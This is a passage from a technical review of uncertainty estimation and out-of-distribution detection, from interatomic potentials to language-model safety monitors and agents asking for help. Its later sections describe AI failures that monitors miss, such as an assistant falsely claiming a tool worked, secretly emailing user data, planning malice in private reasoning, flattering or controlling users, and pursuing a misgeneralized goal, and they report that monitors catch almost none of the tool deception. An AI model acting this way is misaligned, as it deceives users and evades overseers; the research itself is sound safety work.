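| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.73 to 1 |
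| 3 | 9 | 2.83 | 2.70 to 2.96 | 2.25 to 3.50 |

Within the training range, the pointwise fits reach the truth by construction, and more data would not narrow their range.

The range bounds the errors well, but Swinburne and Perez found that the ensemble of fits underestimates typical errors because each fit is as close as possible to $\theta^*$. They therefore find the directions in which the fits vary, record the lowest and highest value along each, and sample parameters uniformly from the resulting hypercube. Since the hypercube has to contain every fit, a single faulty quantum calculation could widen the error bars for many predictions.

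The method adds little computation. Fitting takes about twice as long as Bayesian ridge regression, and prediction takes about the same time. For a tungsten potential with 1,596 parameters and 129,853 training points, the analysis took about 20 minutes on one processor core. The average error estimated from the sampled models was 23% above the measured one. On a four-metal alloy, the method slightly underestimated how often very large errors occur.

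Other methods also judge a distribution over parameters by its averaged predictions. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) tests one on linear regression. In one case, a mixture of two regression models recovers the process that generated the data, and the new posterior accounts for this while the standard alternative does not. Swinburne and Perez found that earlier methods of this general kind became numerically unstable when the noise was very low.

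### Tests on the properties of tungsten

Engineers usually need quantities such as the energy of a crystal defect, which is the difference between two large and nearly equal energies, rather than the energy of one arrangement of atoms. If the potential overestimates both energies by the same amount, the errors cancel, and separate error bars on the two would greatly exaggerate the uncertainty in the difference. Sampling whole parameter settings preserves the cancellation because each sampled potential gives both energies.

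In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) drew 500 potentials from the hypercube and repeated simulations of tungsten with each. On held-out arrangements, the range of the 500 predictions did not include the quantum result for 2.1% of energies and 3.3% of forces. They then tested material properties that the training data did not explicitly cover. The table gives the average ratio of the error to the standard deviation of the 500 predictions. Gaussian error bars of the right width would give a ratio of about 0.8.

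| Property | Cases | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of crystal structures | 12 | 1.21 |
| Volume of crystal structures | 12 | 0.52 |
| Stiffness under compression | 13 | 0.89 |
| Energy of an extra atom in the crystal | 5 | 0.99 |
| Surface energy | 11 | 0.24 |

The full range contained the quantum result in all 53 cases. This is less impressive for surfaces, because their average error was under 5% of the width of the range. For crystal energies, the ratio of 1.21 suggests that the standard deviation was somewhat too small. The cases also aren't independent. Perez and colleagues measured the crystal energies relative to one reference structure, and 11 of the 12 errors have the same sign.

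The spread of the sampled potentials also helped identify unreliable predictions. The best-fit potential ranked the possible positions of an extra atom incorrectly by energy, and that ranking varied widely across the sampled potentials. The ranking of surfaces, which the best-fit potential got almost exactly right, varied little. For an atom hopping into a neighbouring vacancy, the best-fit potential overestimated the energy barrier by about 0.5 electronvolts, which changes the predicted hopping rate at 1,000 kelvin by a factor of about 330. The spread of the sampled barriers was large enough to account for the overestimate.

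Repeating a simulation 500 times takes a lot of computing time for large systems. For two of the tests, Perez and colleagues instead calculated how the result changes with the parameters and extrapolated from a single simulation, which reproduced the full calculations to within 4%.

### Far from the training data

The last row of the parabola table shows a limit of the method. At $x=3$, the range of pointwise fits is ten times as wide as at $x=0.5$, but its upper end is only 3.5, while the true value is 9. Drawing a box around the fits would not extend the range to 9. The training errors show how wrong the line is between 0 and 1, but not how the curve continues outside that interval.

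Swinburne and Perez acknowledge that their theory assumes no strong extrapolation. They report that in practice the method tends to overestimate uncertainty where training data are sparse, but they still recommend separately measuring how unfamiliar each input is. The tungsten tests provide little evidence about strong extrapolation because the training set was built to be as diverse as possible.

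*A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) uses a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. The method groups the training features of each chemical element into clusters and measures an atom's distance from the nearest one. Averaged over neighbouring atoms, this distance had a rank correlation with the force error of 0.50 on familiar data and 0.62 on a different data set. Disagreement among three separately trained networks correlated more strongly with the error, at 0.69 and 0.80, but it takes three times the computation, while the distance adds only a few percent. An ensemble can evidently rank errors well even if its error bars are too narrow.

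The choice of features mattered too. One version did not detect when atoms moved far apart, because the features then shrank towards zero, which is well inside the training distribution. Rescaling the features and recording their original size separately fixed this.

### Whether the method reaches neural networks

The formula for the pointwise fits only works for models that are linear in their parameters. A neural network would need a separate constrained training run for each training point, and Swinburne and Perez leave this problem open.

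Perez and colleagues tested error bounds for MACE-MPA-0, a large network for materials across most of the periodic table. They froze the network and fitted a linear correction to its energy errors, using 256 features per atom. They used half of a large materials database for fitting and the other half for testing, and about 1% of the test energies fell outside the bounds. However, MACE-MPA-0 had already been trained on that database, so the test data were new to the correction but not to the network.

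*Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026) also applies POPS to linear parameters on top of a frozen network and suggests that this "may provide a conservative upper bound" on the uncertainty. This is plausible for the training data, since adjusting all the weights could only improve the fit, but it doesn't follow for new data.

A more basic problem arises when a network is large enough to fit every training point exactly. One setting of the weights then satisfies the coverage condition by itself, so the method need not report any uncertainty, even though other settings that fit equally well may give different predictions for new inputs. POPS therefore detects misspecification but can miss underdetermination, while regret does the opposite.

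### What most uncertainty estimates leave out

The vanishing error bars are one case of a wider problem. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete because they measure how much predictions vary but omit bias, the systematic difference between the average prediction and the truth. Some of this bias comes from a model class that is too small, and the rest comes from finite data and from regularisation towards simple functions, which can bias predictions even when the class contains the truth.

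A network that predicts its own noise level records this bias as noise. If $f$ is the true function, $\hat f$ the fitted one and $\sigma^2$ the real noise variance, the learned variance approaches

$$\hat\sigma^2(x)=\sigma^2(x)+\left(f(x)-\hat f(x)\right)^2.$$

Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a function that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks failed to learn the oscillations, but their predictions there were similar, so the epistemic uncertainty was low and the ensemble counted the misfit as noise in the data. An engineer who trusted this estimate would conclude that neither more data nor a better model could help.

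The ensemble also understated the variation it was meant to measure. Its ten networks shared one training set and differed only in details such as their random starting points. Networks trained on 20 independent data sets, ten per set, varied more. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

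They consider a complete estimate unattainable because no method has access to the true distribution. POPS is a partial exception because, when labels are exact, the training data give the true value at every training point, so the bias there can be observed.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, define a quantity for the part of the problem that comes from the model class. Let $U(q)$ be the average entropy of a model's predictions, $q^*$ the best model in the class and $p$ the truth. The approximation uncertainty gap is

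$$U(q^*)-U(p).$$

If the model class contains the true distribution $p$, then $q^*=p$ and the gap is zero, so a non-zero gap proves misspecification. A zero gap does not rule it out, because a model can have the right amount of uncertainty and still predict the wrong outcomes. For example, suppose label A has a probability of 70% on most inputs and 30% on the rest, but every model has to give the same 70–30 prediction on all inputs. The best model then has the right entropy everywhere but favours the wrong label where A has a probability of 30%.

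This can't happen for a classifier trained with cross-entropy if its model class allows all the logits to be multiplied by any constant, as an ordinary last layer does. At the best fit, a small change in that constant doesn't change the loss to first order, so the average entropy of the model's predictions equals the average loss. The gap then equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and the model, which is zero only if the model is right. But calculating the gap still requires the true entropy $U(p)$, which is also the unknown that prevents us from detecting misspecification from a loss value.

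Alamri and colleagues calculated the true uncertainty in an artificial problem with two classes separated by a curved boundary. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, overestimated this uncertainty however much data it was trained on. With 20,000 examples, widening a small neural network removed the excess uncertainty, which most methods would have labelled as irreducible noise. With only 200 examples, wide networks became overconfident instead.

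### Scoring a prediction together with its input

A second model can look for errors that the first one cannot express. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. For a new input $x$, the original network makes its prediction $\hat y$, and the diffusion model estimates the joint log-likelihood

$$\log p(x,\hat y)=\log p(x)+\log p(\hat y\mid x).$$

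The score is low if the input is unfamiliar or if the prediction doesn't suit the input. No label is needed in use.

The argument for the score is that a network with a small average error can only make large errors where $p(x,\hat y)$ is small. This is only an upper limit on the error, so the error can still be small where the score is low. For example, a straight line that correctly predicts 7 at $x=3$ would get a low score if all the training inputs lay between 0 and 1. The argument also holds with high probability only for data from the training distribution, so the case for using the score on new distributions rests on experiments.

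One experiment on fluid flow shows why the score has to include the prediction. The training data included a chaotic type of flow that the network never learned to predict well. The likelihood of the input alone was highest for these flows, because they resembled the training data, and it classified only 40% of the test cases correctly as reliable or unreliable. The joint likelihood of the input and prediction classified 95% correctly.

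The table gives the AUROC for separating large errors from small ones, followed by the share of all test cases that the method misjudged. An error counts as large if it exceeds 95% of the errors on a small sample of training data.

| Task | AUROC | Accepted despite a large error | Flagged despite a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.936 | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Fluid flow, one type in training | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
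| Fluid flow, three types in training | 0.992 | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Humidity forecasts | 0.992 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.808 | 7.7% | 18.0% |

Four other scores computed from the same kind of joint model averaged AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.927, compared with 0.945 for the likelihood. So most of the benefit seems to come from including the prediction.

The likelihood ranks predictions but doesn't give the size of an error. To estimate error size, Raonić and colleagues fit an exponential curve to about 64 labelled examples from the test distributions. For two wave examples, the curve gave errors of 0.10 and 0.21, close to the actual errors of 0.097 and 0.227. For one of the chaotic flows, it gave 0.578 ± 0.022, but the actual error was 0.451. The likelihoods also can't be used to choose between networks, because one architecture had both higher likelihoods and larger errors than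 two others.

The main drawback is the need to train a separate diffusion model, whose likelihoods are informative only if the model is good. After that, scoring a wave prediction takes 0.02 to 0.21 seconds on one graphics card, and the faster setting was just as accurate as the slower one. On a version of the wave network trained with dropout, the joint likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.955. The better of two methods that estimate uncertainty by randomly deactivating units reached 0.816 and took 0.15 seconds.

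## Language models and agents: what has been tested at scale

Most networks in the earlier experiments were small by today's standards, and researchers knew what data the networks had been trained on. Language models have billions of weights, and their developers seldom publish the training data. Researchers have thoroughly tested only the simplest measures as OOD detectors on language models.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

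A language model first learns to predict text from much of the internet (pretraining), then learns how to behave from a smaller set of examples (post-training). "In-distribution" can refer to the data from either stage. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda on handling unfamiliar situations, Plaut points out that a situation can be new relative to the post-training data but not the pretraining data. For example, a model has probably read many stories about deceitful machines, even if its post-training examples include none.

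Safety classifiers now in use are hard to test on unfamiliar failures. They have trained on so many kinds of failure that finding a new one would be a research project in itself, and developers would soon add it to the next training set. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid this problem by training their own monitors on data that excludes certain known failures. Those failures may still appear in the pretraining data, but they argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in post-training, so excluding the failures from post-training gives a realistic test.

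### A benchmark of held-out failures

The restricted set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from an existing collection. One language model wrote the responses at a chosen level of harmfulness, and another rated how harmful the responses were. A separate set of 533,620 conversations is used to train general instruction following.

The seven test sets have between 583 and 2,203 conversations each. Four contain unusual prompts:

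- jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's refusals
- conversations in which the assistant falsely claims that a software tool worked
- conversations in which it secretly uses a tool, for instance to email the user's data to someone
- programming requests that it answers with insecure code

The other three test sets pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses, in which the assistant plans something malicious in its private reasoning, flatters the user extravagantly or tries to control the user. To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues used a language model to search samples of the data for each set's defining feature. The feature was detected in at least 92.8% of the conversations from each test set and at most 7.8% of those from the training sets. They attribute most of the matches in the training data to the language model's errors.

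The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Its alarm threshold lets through 99% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so the threshold depends on the roughly 22 that score highest. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flags at that threshold.

### Perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance

Feng and colleagues then added OOD detectors to the guard model. One of them uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the usual definition is

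$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a model that gives every token a probability of one fifth has a perplexity of 5. Flagging text with high perplexity therefore applies Bishop's rule, which failed on images of house numbers. Here, the model used to compute perplexity was fine-tuned on the safe training conversations.

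Averaging over tokens can hide a short anomaly. If 10 tokens in a 500-token conversation each have a probability of one in a thousand and the rest one in five, the perplexity rises only from 5 to 5.6. This matches the researchers' results. Perplexity detected flattery fairly well, and flattery affects many tokens, whereas a false claim about a tool takes up only a few.

The other detector fits a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations on safe conversations and measures a new conversation's Mahalanobis distance from it. Unlike perplexity, this detector can be derived as a statistical test. If the activations are Gaussian with a known covariance, the squared distance is Rao's score statistic for a shift in their mean. Perplexity is based on likelihood, which is the optimal detector only if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. Perplexity also normalizes for text length,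 so it differs from the optimal detector even in that case.

The researchers combine the scores by adding a multiple of the OOD score to the guard model's score. They choose the largest multiple that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they don't use the held-out failures to choose it. The table gives recall in percent for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
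|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Malicious planning | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
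| Reported average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

The reported averages include the familiar unsafe conversations in the first row. Recall on the seven unfamiliar sets alone rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of that gain comes from jailbreaks and malicious planning. All four monitors miss nearly everything in the sets on tools and insecure code.

The gain also depends on the threshold. In a separate set of results, whose figures differ slightly from these, adding both detectors raised the average by 1.8 points at a false alarm rate of 0.5% and by 6.1 points at 2%.

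In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. On the largest Gemma model, both detectors together added only 0.4 points, while the Mahalanobis distance alone added 2.6. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model with unsuitable settings. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because their scores were highly correlated.

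Computing the Mahalanobis distance on activations from the pretrained model instead of the guard model gave an average recall of at most 40.0%, little better than using no detector. A survey likewise reports that fine-tuning on in-distribution data can improve OOD detection (*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, 2026).

### Harmless Swahili

Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to test how often a detector flags unfamiliar but harmless inputs, which a benchmark of unsafe conversations can't measure. The guard model alone flagged none of the translations, and adding perplexity raised the share to 10.9%. With the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 98.4%, a higher share than in any of the unsafe sets.

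It correctly flagged nearly all of these conversations as unfamiliar, but every flag was a false alarm for unsafe behaviour. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian reduced the false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. This fix needs little data, but someone first has to notice the problem and confirm that the flagged conversations are harmless.

More varied training data may help more than either detector. For each test set, the researchers trained a guard model on the restricted set plus the other six test sets. With Gemma 2 9B, recall on the held-out set averaged 51.8%, versus 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Recall rose to 81.6% on malicious planning and 40.7% on hidden tool use, but only to 1.9% on insecure code. Some of the improvement comes from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve deception about tools. The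 researchers conclude that varied data helps with some failures but isn't reliable enough to use alone.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often runs past it to the right wall.

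Going to the coin and going to the wall earn the same reward in training, so the agent's mistake is a case of underdetermination. The model class isn't necessarily misspecified, since the same kind of agent makes the mistake less often when the coin is placed randomly in some training levels.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent could use OOD scores to decide when to ask for help. They ran the agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the score crossed a threshold, a second agent trained on such levels chose the next action. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and anything else earned 0. They compared methods at equal rates of asking for help.

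Five scores based on the agent's action probabilities or logits, including the maximum softmax probability and the entropy, performed about equally well. Deep SVDD did better. It trains a network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere, then scores a new input by its distance from the centre. But asking at random moments did about as well as Deep SVDD and clearly better than the other five scores.

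With the five scores, the agent usually asked for help only after it had reached the wall and found no coin. To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves, which a real system could not do. The policy that received the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

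The agent's features therefore seem not to represent the coin at all, and the classifier that could not distinguish dogs from cats had the same problem.

Plaut reports a newer version of the experiment, in which asking for help hands over control for the rest of the level. The two best methods were simple: the agent asked either when the maximum softmax probability was low or with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was on the screen. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. The differences were small, with average scores between roughly 8 and 10 out of 10. The maximum softmax probability did worse than random asking in the earlier version, so the ranking depends on how the help works.

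The fixed-probability rule succeeds because an agent that misses the coin keeps playing. If it asks for help with 1% probability at each step, it has a 39% chance of having asked after 50 steps and an 87% chance after 200. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often arrive too late.

Deep SVDD is also weak outside this game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Many of the test tasks changed the difficulty or appearance of the environment rather than the goal. Scores based on the agent's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, and no method was the best in more than three. Once again, asking for help at random did surprisingly well.

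All these agents are small networks trained on simulated tasks. Plaut knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models, partly because their training distribution is hard to specify.

### Curvature on adapter weights

There is much less evidence on the formal measures. Researchers have computed Fisher information for language models, but mostly to improve calibration. There seem to be no published results on how well it separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones in models of this size.

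The usual approach restricts the calculation to an adapter, a small set of weights added for fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable product $BA$ to it, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Laplace-LoRA, a method from 2024, fits a Gaussian distribution over the adapter weights, centred on their trained values. As *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, it uses the Fisher information in place of the exact curvature. If $g$ is the gradient of an output with respect to the adapter weights, the output's variance is approximately

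$$g^{\top}\left(\mathcal{F}+\lambda I\right)^{-1}g,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fisher information summed over the fine-tuning data and $\lambda$ comes from the prior. This has the same form as the score statistic and the approximate regret. Like regret, it leaves out errors that no setting of the adapter could fix, and it treats the billions of frozen weights as certain.

The full matrix for this one adapter would have 4.3 billion entries. Kronecker factoring, the two-matrix approximation from the layer-wise score test, reduces this to about 34 million, which is still twice the size of the frozen weight matrix. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Laplace-LoRA therefore has to compress the factors further, and that it also needs backpropagation for new inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction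 Analysis* (2025) describes the overhead as similar to standard training, but a monitor also has to run backpropagation while in use.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, include Laplace-LoRA in a benchmark of Bayesian adapters for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They criticise the usual tests because fine-tuning barely changes the results. For example, it raised accuracy on one set of science questions only from 91.2% to 91.8%. In such a test, dividing the logits by a single fitted constant was often competitive with two newer Bayesian methods. The differences between methods also disappeared as the training set grew, as one would expect if Bayesian uncertainty shrinks with more data.

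Most tests under distribution shift don't measure detection. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), an ensemble of adapters on Llama 3.1 8B answered 87.4% of questions correctly on the data set used for fine-tuning and 44.4% on physics questions. A warning that the physics questions were unfamiliar would be useful, but the comparison reports only accuracy, calibration and log-loss, which don't show whether the uncertainty could have separated them from the familiar questions.

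### Doing without the training data

Estimating the curvature of the whole model also requires its training data or a substitute. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, show how a substitute can bias the result. They fine-tuned a small language model on newsgroup posts and estimated its curvature from one group of topics at a time. Each estimate made the model look too certain about the topics used to compute it. Ignoring curvature altogether preserved the full calculation's ranking of inputs better than any of these estimates, with a rank correlation of 0.979 compared with 0.920 to 0.962.

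They therefore replace the inverse curvature with the identity matrix, which leaves the squared gradient norm. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass and needs no training data. They cite, among other precedents, Bergamin and colleagues' work on density models, where the gradient norm sometimes beat the score statistic but did far worse when the training images were house numbers.

Grünefeld and colleagues tested how well their measure detected wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. Combined with an estimate of label noise, it had an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, which was the best average result among the methods they compared. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it was close to chance. Broader evidence supports using the maximum softmax probability for this purpose. Plaut reports that it predicted which multiple-choice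 answers were correct across 15 language models and five data sets, even though the probabilities of models fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated. The predictions were better for more capable models.
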